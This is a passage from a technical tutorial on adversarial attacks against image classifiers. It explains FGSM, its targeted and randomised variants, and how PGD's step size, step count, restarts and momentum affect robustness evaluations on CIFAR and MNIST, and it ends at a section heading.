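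A corner is also as far from the original image as the box allows, and the linear approximation can become less accurate over that distance.

The gradient is the only part of the step that takes much computation. The attack program runs one forward pass through the network to get the loss, then one backward pass through the layers to get all 3,072 derivatives. Without the backward pass, an attacker could estimate the derivatives by changing one pixel value at a time and rerunning the network, but this would take 3,072 extra forward passes per image. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass. An attack with K steps needs K gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

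### A worked example at CIFAR scale

If a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, FGSM raises the score by adding 8/255 to each value with a positive weight and subtracting 8/255 from each value with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.000314, so the total increase is 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96.

If each sign is instead chosen by tossing a coin, the contributions have the same size as before but mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √3072 × 0.000314, or 0.017. FGSM therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as typical random noise that changes every pixel value by the same amount. Noise would need a radius of 1.74 to have the same typical effect, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

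A rough gradient can be good enough for the attack, because not every sign has to be right. If a share q of the signs is correct, the score moves by (2q − 1) × 0.96. With 75% correct the shift is 0.48, and with 60% it is 0.19, which is still 11 times the typical effect of noise. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient.

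Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how far ahead the correct class was, and a real network's derivatives vary a lot in size. But the cancellation also occurs in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with random sign noise added, to test whether noise could replace adversarial examples in training. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

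### The argument from linearity

Before FGSM, researchers tended to blame adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through image space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Finding an adversarial image required a slow constrained optimisation.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to networks being nearly linear, a property designers favour because it makes networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, passes a positive input through unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. If the whole network is close to linear, a perturbation that is optimal for a linear approximation should also cause errors in the network, and they used FGSM to test this. When they followed the FGSM direction away from an image, they found wrong labels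 over continuous stretches rather than in small pockets.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM is exact: it finds the worst perturbation in the box. This is because the loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum, and FGSM shifts that sum as far as the limit allows. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model, because a single perturbation usually can't line up with every class's weights at once.

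They tested FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional maxout network, an image network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. With ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The attack takes little compute, yet it left accuracy at 12.85%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

The attack's ε = 0.1 applies to preprocessed data, not pixel values, so it can't be read as 25.5 levels, about three times the usual 8. The only detail given about the preprocessing, in a footnote, is that it gave the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. *Maxout Networks* (2013), which introduced the architecture, describes its CIFAR-10 preprocessing as global contrast normalisation followed by ZCA whitening. Contrast normalisation rescales each image by its own contrast, so the same ε allows a smaller pixel change in a low-contrast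 image than in a high-contrast one. Whitening then mixes the pixel values to remove the correlations between them, so each new value depends on many old ones. A box in the whitened coordinates is therefore a skewed shape in pixel space, and no single factor converts 0.1 into levels.

The perturbation was a fifth of a standard deviation, while 8/255 is about an eighth of one for CIFAR-10's red channel, so by this measure the 2014 attack was perhaps one and a half times as large. This comparison ignores whitening, which amplifies fine detail because fine detail varies little in photographs. Converting back to pixels therefore shrinks a perturbation made of fine detail and enlarges a smooth one. The 87.15% error rate is good evidence that one step can make a standard network misclassify most images, but it isn't directly comparable with results at 8/255.

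*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* reports that FGSM at 16 pixel levels, twice the usual radius, left a standard 20-layer ResNet with 12.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network worked on 24-by-24 crops, so the attack could change 1,728 values instead of the 3,072 in a full image.

The linearity explanation for the attack has held up less well than the attack itself. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a linear model's ordinary score grows with the number of pixels just as the attack's effect does, so the ratio between them stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They also built a two-class image problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The right half of each image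 is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is always noise. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so changing its answer requires changing the right half enough that people would change their answer too.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate for a different reason. Designers usually start training with random weights scaled in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. The attack's effect then grows with √n instead of n, so doubling an image's width and height would double the effect, not quadruple it. With these starting weights, the ordinary score stays about the same size as the attack's effect grows, whereas with Tanay and Griffin's trained weights the score grows too, because those weights line up with the images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the growth in the attack's effect persists in deep networks after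 training, though strong regularisation weakens it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity. This doesn't affect the derivation of FGSM, because the step only needs the linear approximation to be good enough across one small box, whether or not linearity is why adversarial examples exist.

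### Aiming at a class

The targeted version of FGSM lowers the loss computed with a chosen wrong class t, so the sign of the step flips:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇_x L(θ, x, t))

Kurakin and colleagues chose t either at random from the wrong classes or as the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the unmodified image. The least-likely-class step takes no more computation than FGSM, because one forward pass gives the ten or hundred probabilities, the program targets the class with the smallest, and one backward pass gives the gradient.

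Kurakin and colleagues targeted the least likely class to get more interesting errors on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are quite different. CIFAR-100 falls between the two, since some of its classes, such as its kinds of tree, are similar.

The two kinds of step use the network's scores differently. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss for the true class y gives

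∇L = sum over all i ≠ y of p_i·(∇z_i − ∇z_y)

so each wrong class pulls in proportion to its probability, and the likeliest wrong class usually dominates. FGSM mostly heads for the runner-up. The least-likely-class step heads for the class that is hardest to reach, and if it falls short it may still land in some other wrong class.

A single step can also go too far. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that a large targeted step may carry an image past the target class, and that a step size that works for one image may fail for another of the same class. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet figures look like a case of this. Under the least-likely-class step, their standard model had 30.8% accuracy at a limit of 2 levels, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. Worst-case accuracy can't rise as the limit grows, so the attack became weaker at 16, because it always moves to a corner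 of the box and skips the smaller changes inside. An attacker can guard against this by also trying shorter steps in the same direction, each of which takes one forward pass.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step succeeded every time when the target was frog or truck, but only 24.7% of the time when it was airplane. The average over the ten classes was 75.3%.

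The attacker doesn't always need the true label. Kurakin and colleagues list a version of FGSM that uses the network's prediction instead. The two versions are identical for images that the network classifies correctly. If the network already misclassifies an image, the prediction-based version pushes the image away from the wrong class and may cause the network to classify it correctly, so an evaluator should count such images as errors before running the attack.

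### A random step first

FGSM relies on the gradient at exactly one point, the original image. If the loss surface is bumpy there, the gradient may be a poor guide to the rest of the box. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed a small random move before measuring the gradient. Their attack, R+FGSM, has a second setting α, smaller than ε, and works as follows:

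1. Choose a random sign for each pixel value and move the value by α in that direction. Call the result x̃.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x̃.
3. Move each value of x̃ by ε − α along the sign of this new gradient.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The two moves add up to at most ε, so the image stays in the box. The attack needs only one gradient, so it takes the same amount of compute as FGSM.

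Tramèr and colleagues set α = ε/2 in their tests. With ε = 8/255, each value would first move 4 levels in a random direction and then 4 levels along the gradient's sign. The two directions agree for about half the values, which move 8 levels in total, while the rest return to where they started. In the worked example above, R+FGSM would therefore shift the score by about 0.48 instead of 0.96. The random step halves the attack's effect on a linear model, so it can help only where the loss isn't linear.

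The random move did help on ImageNet, where Tramèr and colleagues applied the least-likely-class step with and without it to 10,000 images at a radius of 16/256. It raised the error rate of a standard Inception v3 network from 69.6% to 80.0% and also helped against their two other standard networks. They concluded that the loss is generally less smooth close to the original images. Reduced overshooting could also explain part of the gain, because with α = ε/2 about half the pixel values end up unchanged and the step is shorter overall. For a network trained on one-step attacks, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, so its apparent resistance had depended heavily on where the attacker measured the gradient.

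*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the plain one-step attack as weak by modern standards because it uses one gradient and no randomness. The paper still considers it highly effective against models without robust training.

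## Projected gradient descent and its settings

FGSM moves the image to a corner of the box using only the gradient at the original image, and some of the gradient's signs may be wrong by the time the image gets there. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated FGSM steps with a smaller radius, α, and computes a new gradient before each one. It also requires choosing several settings that FGSM doesn't have.

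### The algorithm

The inputs are an image x with true label y, a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps K.

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel value, add it, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives the starting image x^0.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image x^t.
3. Move every pixel value by α along the sign of its derivative: z = x^t + α·sign(g).
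4. Clip each value of z to its permitted interval, from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). This gives x^(t+1).
5. Go back to line 2 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Output one of the images visited.

The intervals in line 4 stay fixed around the original image x, so the total change never exceeds ε, however many steps the attack takes. Clipping z gives the nearest point in the box, which is called a projection. The word "descent" is less apt because the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues described it as descent on the negative loss, and the name has remained in use, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes.

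Published versions differ in which image they return on line 6. The simplest versions return the last image. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, stop their own variant as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, keep the image with the highest loss. The safest way to measure robust accuracy is to count the attack as successful if the network misclassifies any visited image. This takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass in line 2 already gives the label and only the last image needs another forward pass. The highest-loss image is usually a good choice, but Robey and colleagues' example showed that the network can still classify an image with a higher loss correctly.

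PGD grew out of the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues published in 2016. The earlier method uses the same sign step and clipping but starts at the original image. They set α to one pixel level and the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), with ε in pixel levels, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They called this a heuristic for taking enough steps to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, implements the basic iterative method as PGD with the random start switched off.

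### An example with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the attacker changes them by a and b levels, each between −8 and 8. Let the loss, up to a constant, be

3a + b − 0.4ab

Its derivatives are 3 − 0.4b with respect to a and 1 − 0.4a with respect to b. Both are positive at the original image, (0, 0), so FGSM raises both values by the full 8 levels to (8, 8), where the loss is 24 + 8 − 25.6 = 6.4. Raising either value alone increases the loss, but the last term subtracts from it when both are raised, and the gradient at (0, 0) doesn't show this.

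PGD with α = 2, started at the original image to keep things simple, takes this path:

| Steps taken | (a, b) | Gradient there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (2.2, 0.2) | 6.4 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (1.4, −0.6) | 9.6 |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (2.2, −1.4) | 15.2 |
| 4 | (8, 0) | (3, −2.2) | 24 |
| 5 | (8, −2) | (3.8, −2.2) | 28.4 |
| 6 | (8, −4) | (4.6, −2.2) | 32.8 |
| 7 | (8, −6) | (5.4, −2.2) | 37.2 |
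| 8 | (8, −8) | (6.2, −2.2) | 41.6 |

The first step, of 2 levels, gives as high a loss as FGSM's full step of 8. Once a passes 2.5, the derivative with respect to b turns negative and the attack starts decreasing b. From the fifth step on, the sign step would take a beyond 8, so clipping keeps it at 8 while b continues to fall. The loss of 41.6 at (8, −8) is the highest in the box. Stopping after seven steps would have given a loss of 37.2.

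### How many steps

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with 7 steps of 2 pixel levels at ε = 8. For their hardest test they increased the number of steps to 20 and kept the other settings, reporting that other choices didn't lower accuracy significantly. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, which uses one gradient, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. FGSM alone therefore caused three quarters of the drop seen with 20-step PGD.

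*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy after each step for another robust CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18. The attack used a limit of 8/255, a random start and a step size tuned for seven steps. Accuracy was 65.5% after the first step, then 52.8%, 46.7%, 44.9%, 43.8%, 43.4% and 43.2%. The last step lowered it by a quarter of a point, or about 24 of the 10,000 test images.

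Step counts well above 20 still help the attack a little. Chiang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had released, and accuracy fell from 47.04% with 20 steps to 45.29% with 100. (The released network seems to come from a slightly different training run than the one in the 2017 paper, which had 45.8% after 20 steps.) Croce and Hein ran up to 1,000 steps on the same network, with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

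A count such as "PGD-100" is therefore hard to interpret without the step size.

### How large a step

A pixel value can move by at most K·α over the whole attack. If K·α is less than ε, an attack that starts at the original image can't reach the edge of the box, where most pixel values need to end up. If K·α equals ε, a pixel value reaches the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction. In the two-pixel example, b has to change direction. It rises by 4 levels and then falls by 12, so it travels 16 levels, twice the radius, to end up 8 levels from where it began.

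Changing α in the example changes the number of steps but barely changes the total distance. The attack takes 14 steps to reach the maximum with α = 1, 5 with α = 3, and 4 with α = 4, so b moves 14 to 16 levels in each case. Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives 10 steps of one level, a total distance of 1.25ε. In this example, their method would stop at (8, −4), where the loss is 32.8.

A random start makes the requirement stricter, because a pixel value may begin at one edge when its best position is at the other, 2ε away. Mądry and colleagues accounted for this when they tested their networks at many radii. They took 100 steps and set α to 2.5ε/100, so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. For K steps, the rule is α = 2.5ε/K, which gives a total distance of 2.5ε, or 0.5ε more than the width of the box.

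Their own training attack didn't meet this standard, because its seven steps of 2 levels cover only 14 levels and the box is 16 levels wide. The 20-step version covers 40 levels. Some of the 4.2-point difference between the two attacks could come from the extra distance rather than the additional gradients, but they ran no test to separate the two.

Most people now use simpler rules. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) lists 20 steps of 2/255 as a common setting for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, which is what Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of ε/4 and also describes its step size as common practice. These two settings give the same attack at ε = 8/255 but differ at other radii. The 2.5ε/K rule also gives a step of 2/255 at ε = 8/255 if the attack takes ten steps. With ε = 1/255, a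 step of 2/255 crosses the whole box, so each step moves every pixel value with a nonzero derivative to an edge, and the attack never tests values in between. With ε = 16/255, the same step is only ε/8. A step size proportional to ε avoids both problems.

Too short a step can make PGD weaker than FGSM, as a recent case outside image classification shows. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) studies classifiers of tabular security data. In an earlier paper, the same team had found PGD weaker than FGSM, and reviewers objected that an iterated version of FGSM should be stronger. The team then ran PGD for ten steps at each of five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with every increase and overtook FGSM at 0.05. If the radius is 0.3, ten steps of 0.02 cover only 0.2 and can't reach the edge, whereas FGSM reaches it in one step. The paper recommends α = ε/K. By Mądry and colleagues'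 argument that is still too short, because the attack can then reach the edge only if it never changes direction.

A step that is too long fails in a different way. With α = 8 in the two-pixel example, the first step goes from (0, 0) to (8, 8). Both derivatives are negative there, −0.2 and −2.2, so the second step goes back to (0, 0) and the third returns to (8, 8). A thousand steps alternate between these two images and never get above 6.4. A program that outputs the last image after an even number of steps returns the original picture.

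An attack on a real network changes thousands of pixel values that don't all cycle together, so the damage is milder. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for PGD with 100 steps from each of five starting points at a limit of 8/255. The first network is the one Mądry's group released, and the second is an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Shafahi and colleagues.

| Step size | Mądry's released network | Shafahi's network |
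|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 44.93% | 44.45% |
| ε/4 | 44.83% | 45.60% |
| 2ε | 46.46% | 48.83% |

On Mądry's network, steps of ε/10 and ε/4 work about equally well, and a step of 2ε weakens the attack by about 1.6 points. On Shafahi's network, the gap between the best and worst step sizes is more than 4 points. Adding more steps at 2ε there would help little, because the attack has mostly stopped making progress. But on a few networks with misleading gradients, 2ε was the best choice by a wide margin. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a long step works there as a kind of informed random search.

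### Starting points and restarts

On a well-behaved robust network, a random start alone barely changes the result. Yang, Chen and colleagues ran 7-step PGD on their ResNet-18 and got 43.20% with a random start and 43.27% from the original image, a difference of 7 images. A random start does help where the loss is bumpy near the original image, as Tramèr and colleagues found for the single-step attack. It can also break a cycle. In the example with α = 8, an attack that starts at (1, −1) instead of (0, 0) moves to (8, 7), then (8, −1), and reaches the maximum at (8, −8) on the third step.

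The random start matters because it makes restarts possible. Without it, PGD is deterministic, so a second run would repeat the first. The evaluator can attack the same image from ten random starting points and count the image as robust only if all ten attacks fail.

Restarts reduce the chance that an attack finds only a lower peak, such as the one the two-pixel loss has at (−8, 8). The loss there is 9.6, and moving either value back into the box lowers it. An attack that starts at (−8, 0) with α = 2 climbs diagonally to (0, 8), where the derivative with respect to a has just turned negative, and then moves left to (−8, 8). Further steps leave it there, with less than a quarter of the loss at the higher peak. For very small α, about 24% of starting points in the box lead to this lower peak. Two independent starts would both end there about 6% of the time, and five would all do so less than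 once in a thousand attempts.

In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein say that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. On Mądry's released network, restarts help about as much as a longer run. Chiang and colleagues found that ten starts of 20 steps lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%, while one start of 100 steps lowered it to 45.29% with half as many gradient computations.

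Mądry and colleagues reported combinations of steps and restarts for their robust MNIST network, but not for CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.3 with a step size of 0.01, one start of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, and one of 100 steps left 91.8%. Twenty starts of 40 steps left 90.4%, and twenty of 100 steps left 89.3%. Restarts helped more than extra steps, but twenty 40-step starts needed eight times as many gradients as the single 100-step run. The 100-step runs could also move farther, since 40 steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4 in a box 0.6 wide.

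According to Mądry and colleagues, using several starts per batch during adversarial training has no benefit, because each image gets a new starting point in the next pass through the data.

### Momentum and random step sizes

Cycling suggests a remedy, which is to let each move depend partly on the one before. Croce and Hein's version first computes z, the clipped result of an ordinary PGD step, and then moves to

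x^(t+1) = clip( x^t + 0.75·(z − x^t) + 0.25·(x^t − x^(t−1)) )

The last term, called momentum, adds a quarter of the previous move. If two successive steps point in opposite directions, it shortens the second. In the cycle with α = 8, the first step still goes to (8, 8). The ordinary second step would return to (0, 0), but three quarters of that move plus a quarter of the previous one leads to (4, 4). The attack then goes to (6, −3) and (8, −8), reaching the maximum in four steps.

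The measurements on Mądry's released network are consistent with this. Momentum made almost no difference to accuracy with a step size of ε/10 (44.94% with it, 44.93% without) or ε/4 (44.81% and 44.83%). At 2ε it lowered accuracy from 46.46% to 44.99%, recovering most of the attack strength lost to the oversized step. The two CIFAR-100 networks behaved similarly. On one, momentum lowered accuracy from 33.17% to 32.76% at 2ε but left it at 33.0% at ε/10. Over 43 networks, 31 of them for CIFAR-10, momentum with a step of ε/4 was the best of the six fixed settings on average. The best setting still varied between networks, which led Croce and Hein to design an attack that adjusts its own step size.

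Chiang and colleagues broke up the cycles with randomness instead. At every step, they drew a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2α, so the average was still α. With 20 steps, this lowered accuracy on the released network to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for ordinary PGD. With 100 steps, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 45.20% and 45.29%. They also found that ordinary PGD improves on Mądry and colleagues' results when its fixed step size is tuned, so part of the gain at 20 steps is probably because ordinary PGD's step size wasn't ideal.

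### Sign or raw gradient

If the loss is linear, a single-step attack increases it most by moving every pixel value the full radius in the direction of the gradient's sign. This argument for the sign is weaker for PGD, because no single step has to use up the radius. PGD could instead step along the gradient itself, so that values with larger derivatives move further, and rely on clipping to enforce the limit.

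Mądry and colleagues justified using the gradient's sign by saying that it makes the step size simpler to choose. A sign step of 2 levels moves each value by 2 levels on any network, whereas the length of a raw gradient step depends on the size of the derivatives, which are tiny on a robust network. When Yang, Chen and colleagues tuned both versions, they searched between 0.2ε and 2ε for the sign step but had to search multipliers from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for the raw gradient.

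Even after tuning, the raw gradient did worse on their ResNet-18, leaving 44.54% accuracy after seven steps, while the sign left 43.19%. By then, 86.9% of the pixel values in the sign attack's perturbations were at the edge of the box, compared with only 59.1% for the raw gradient, where many values hadn't moved from zero.

They trace part of this to clipping. Suppose raw steps have changed a pixel value by +20 levels, and the next step changes it by −5. The clipped attack has already cut the 20 to the limit of 8, so the change drops to 3, and one weak gradient has outweighed several strong ones. Their alternative, RGD, stores the unclipped 20 and reduces it to 15. It clips only the copy it feeds to the network, where the change stays at 8. RGD uses no sign function and needs no extra gradients. It put 70.6% of the values at the edge and left 42.88% accuracy, making it slightly stronger than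 sign-based PGD.

The sign isn't essential, but replacing it with RGD gains little at the usual radius of 8/255. On four CIFAR-10 networks, RGD beat ordinary PGD by 0.03 to 0.36 points at that radius and by 0.3 to 0.8 points at 16/255. On five CIFAR-100 networks at 16/255, RGD beat PGD on four and tied on the fifth, and even the plain raw gradient did better than the sign on three. All these attacks used seven steps. When Yang, Chen and colleagues increased the number to 20, the gap between RGD and PGD shrank, so RGD is mostly useful when an attack can compute only a few gradients.

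They also offer a theorem to explain why steps that change more pixel values work better. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, it gives an upper bound on how much the loss can increase at each step. The bound grows with the size of the change, so a small change can't raise the loss much, but a large change isn't guaranteed to. In the cycle at α = 8, for example, large changes don't raise the loss at all.

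*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) raises a more recent objection to the sign, which concerns convergence. Taking the sign amounts to dividing each component of the gradient by its absolute value, so PGD is an ordinary gradient method whose step size depends on the current gradient. Such a method may never converge, even on convex problems, which are normally easy to optimise. If the loss peaks when one pixel value has changed by 5 levels, steps of 2 from zero go to 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 and so on, however flat the loss becomes near the peak. The paper replaces the sign with a scaling based on all the gradients so far, as AdaGrad does in network training, and adds momentum.

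Oscillation is a problem for pixel values whose best position lies inside the box. Values whose best position is at an edge stop oscillating once they reach it, because each step pushes them outwards and clipping returns them to the same place. Yang, Chen and colleagues' figure of 86.9% suggests that most values on a robust CIFAR-10 network are at an edge, which may be why the method works so well despite its poor guarantees.

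### How close PGD comes to the best gradient attack

A loss with many peaks of very different heights, like the two in the example, would make PGD unreliable. Mądry and colleagues checked whether networks have such losses. They attacked five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both a standard and an adversarially trained network. They started from 100,000 random points for each image and continued every run until the loss stopped rising.

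For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the standard ones. The runs' end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box apparently contains a great many separate peaks of almost equal height, so it matters little which one a run finds.

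From this they conjectured that PGD is close to the best possible first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the image. They acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may exist, but if 100,000 starts don't find one, other gradient methods will probably have trouble finding it too. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all first-order attacks.

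They also tested the conjecture by attacking their robust networks in other ways. PGD on a different loss, the gap between the correct and incorrect logits, left 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 steps, which made it slightly weaker than 20 steps on cross-entropy. It was slightly weaker on MNIST too, and attacks computed on other networks did much less damage to the CIFAR-10 network. These results support the conjecture, but they test only a few attacks from the whole class, and the published results of the 100,000-start study cover only ten images. Similar cross-entropy losses at every peak also don't rule out that some other loss would lead to an image the network misclassifies.

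Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack, three of whose four component attacks use gradients, to lower the accuracy of Mądry's released network at 8/255 from the 47.04% they list as published to 44.04%. Ordinary PGD with a step of ε/4, 100 steps and five starts lowered it to 44.83%, so better settings account for 2.2 points of the 3-point drop and everything else in AutoAttack for 0.8. These results largely support the conjecture for the network that prompted it. But on several CIFAR-10 networks trained with other defences, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by tens of percentage points more than PGD did at any step size Croce and Hein tried.

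## When one step does as well as many on standard models

A 20-step PGD attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. At the usual radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the extra steps make PGD much stronger against standard models, even though these models have no defence against either attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks that they had trained only on unmodified images. The smaller one kept 27.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.8% under PGD, and the widened one kept 32.7% and 3.5%. In both cases, more than a quarter of the test images withstood FGSM but not PGD.

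A single-step attack does nearly as well as an iterative one at much smaller radii, where the loss is nearly linear across the l-infinity box. The two attacks can also score alike because both fool the model on almost every image, because the evaluator set up the iterative attack badly, or because the score counts errors rather than measuring the loss. Of these explanations, only near-linearity implies that the single step found roughly what the iterative attack would have found.

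### FGSM and PGD on the same models

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) attacked a range of standard networks at 8/255, using ten steps of 2/255 for PGD. The networks included well-known hand-designed ones, such as ResNet-18, and ones found by neural architecture search, an automated search for good designs, such as NSGA-Net. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) gives figures for an undefended CIFAR-100 baseline at ε = 0.01, which is about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

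| Source | Standard model | Radius | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Simple ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Devaguptapu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| Devaguptapu and colleagues | NSGA-Net, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| Devaguptapu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 17.1% | 6.1% |
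| Devaguptapu and colleagues | NSGA-Net, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 34.9% | 2.3% |
| *Explainability-Guided Defense* | Baseline, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 30.4% | 23.1% |

PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM in all of these pairs. The gap is smallest at the smallest radius, where it is 7 points. On CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur and similar damage, the baseline in the same paper averaged 70.3% accuracy under FGSM and 50.5% under PGD at ε = 0.01.

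FGSM can also rank models in the wrong order. On both datasets, NSGA-Net looks more robust than ResNet-18 under FGSM but less robust under PGD. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) reports a similar pattern across 6,466 standard-trained designs from one search space. A model's rank under an attack at one radius predicted its rank under the same attack at another radius better than it predicted its rank under a different attack.

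Devaguptapu and colleagues report suspiciously high accuracies. Their ResNet-18 keeps 24.3% accuracy under PGD, whereas Redgrave and Czajka's standard CIFAR-10 network had 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and only 5.6% at 2/255. A poor step size is an unlikely cause, because PGD with automatic step-size adjustment and ten restarts lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy only to 23.1%. A true radius well below 8/255 would explain the high accuracies, and applying the limit to normalised pixel values is a common cause of such an error. The two attacks presumably shared the same limit, so their results can still be compared with each other.

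*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) tests a finer series of radii. Its attacks aim to fool a membership test, which guesses whether an image was in the model's training set, rather than to cause wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the score was 42.3% for unmodified images. At 2/255, FGSM raised it to 65.0% and PGD to 72.1%, so FGSM's single step achieved 76% of PGD's increase. That share was 71% on CIFAR-10 at 3/255 and 72% on CIFAR-100 at 2/255.

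That paper also compares FGSM with PGD at radii up to 8/255. FGSM's single step achieved 81% of PGD's increase at 1/255, 37% at 6/255 and 20% at 8/255. Between 6/255 and 8/255, FGSM's score fell from 64.1% to 56.8%, while PGD's rose from 93.1% to 95.6%. The attacks' goal there isn't misclassification, so the exact percentages don't carry over, but they maximise a function of the image in the same way.

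### Why a small box helps

If the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere in the box, the linear approximation behind FGSM is exact there, because the straight line from x to any permitted x + δ stays inside the box. The FGSM step maximises this approximation over the box, so no image in the box has a higher loss than the FGSM image, and further steps cannot increase the loss.

It is enough to meet a weaker condition, that no derivative changes sign anywhere in the box, even if the derivatives vary a great deal in size. As any permitted image moves in a straight line to the corner that FGSM chooses, each pixel value either stays the same or changes in the direction that raises the loss. The loss therefore never falls along the way, so it is at least as high at the corner as at the starting point.

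The two-pixel loss from the previous section, 3a + b − 0.4ab, shows where the condition fails. Its derivative with respect to b is positive until a reaches 2.5, and its derivative with respect to a is positive until b reaches 7.5. For a radius r, FGSM goes to (r, r), where the loss is 4r − 0.4r². Of the other corners, (r, −r) has the highest loss, 2r + 0.4r². The two losses are equal at r = 2.5.

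| Radius | Loss after FGSM | Highest loss in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 41.6 |

For the same loss function, FGSM achieves the largest possible increase in loss up to a radius of 2.5, and nearly the largest just beyond it. At a radius of 8, it achieves 15% of the possible increase and raises the loss no more than it does at a radius of 2. A statement such as "FGSM works as well as PGD on this model" is therefore incomplete without a radius.

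Mądry and colleagues write that at smaller radii, the loss of real networks is often linear enough around the original image for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those from PGD. As the radius grows, the perturbations that PGD finds align less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some even point partly against it.

### Gradient alignment

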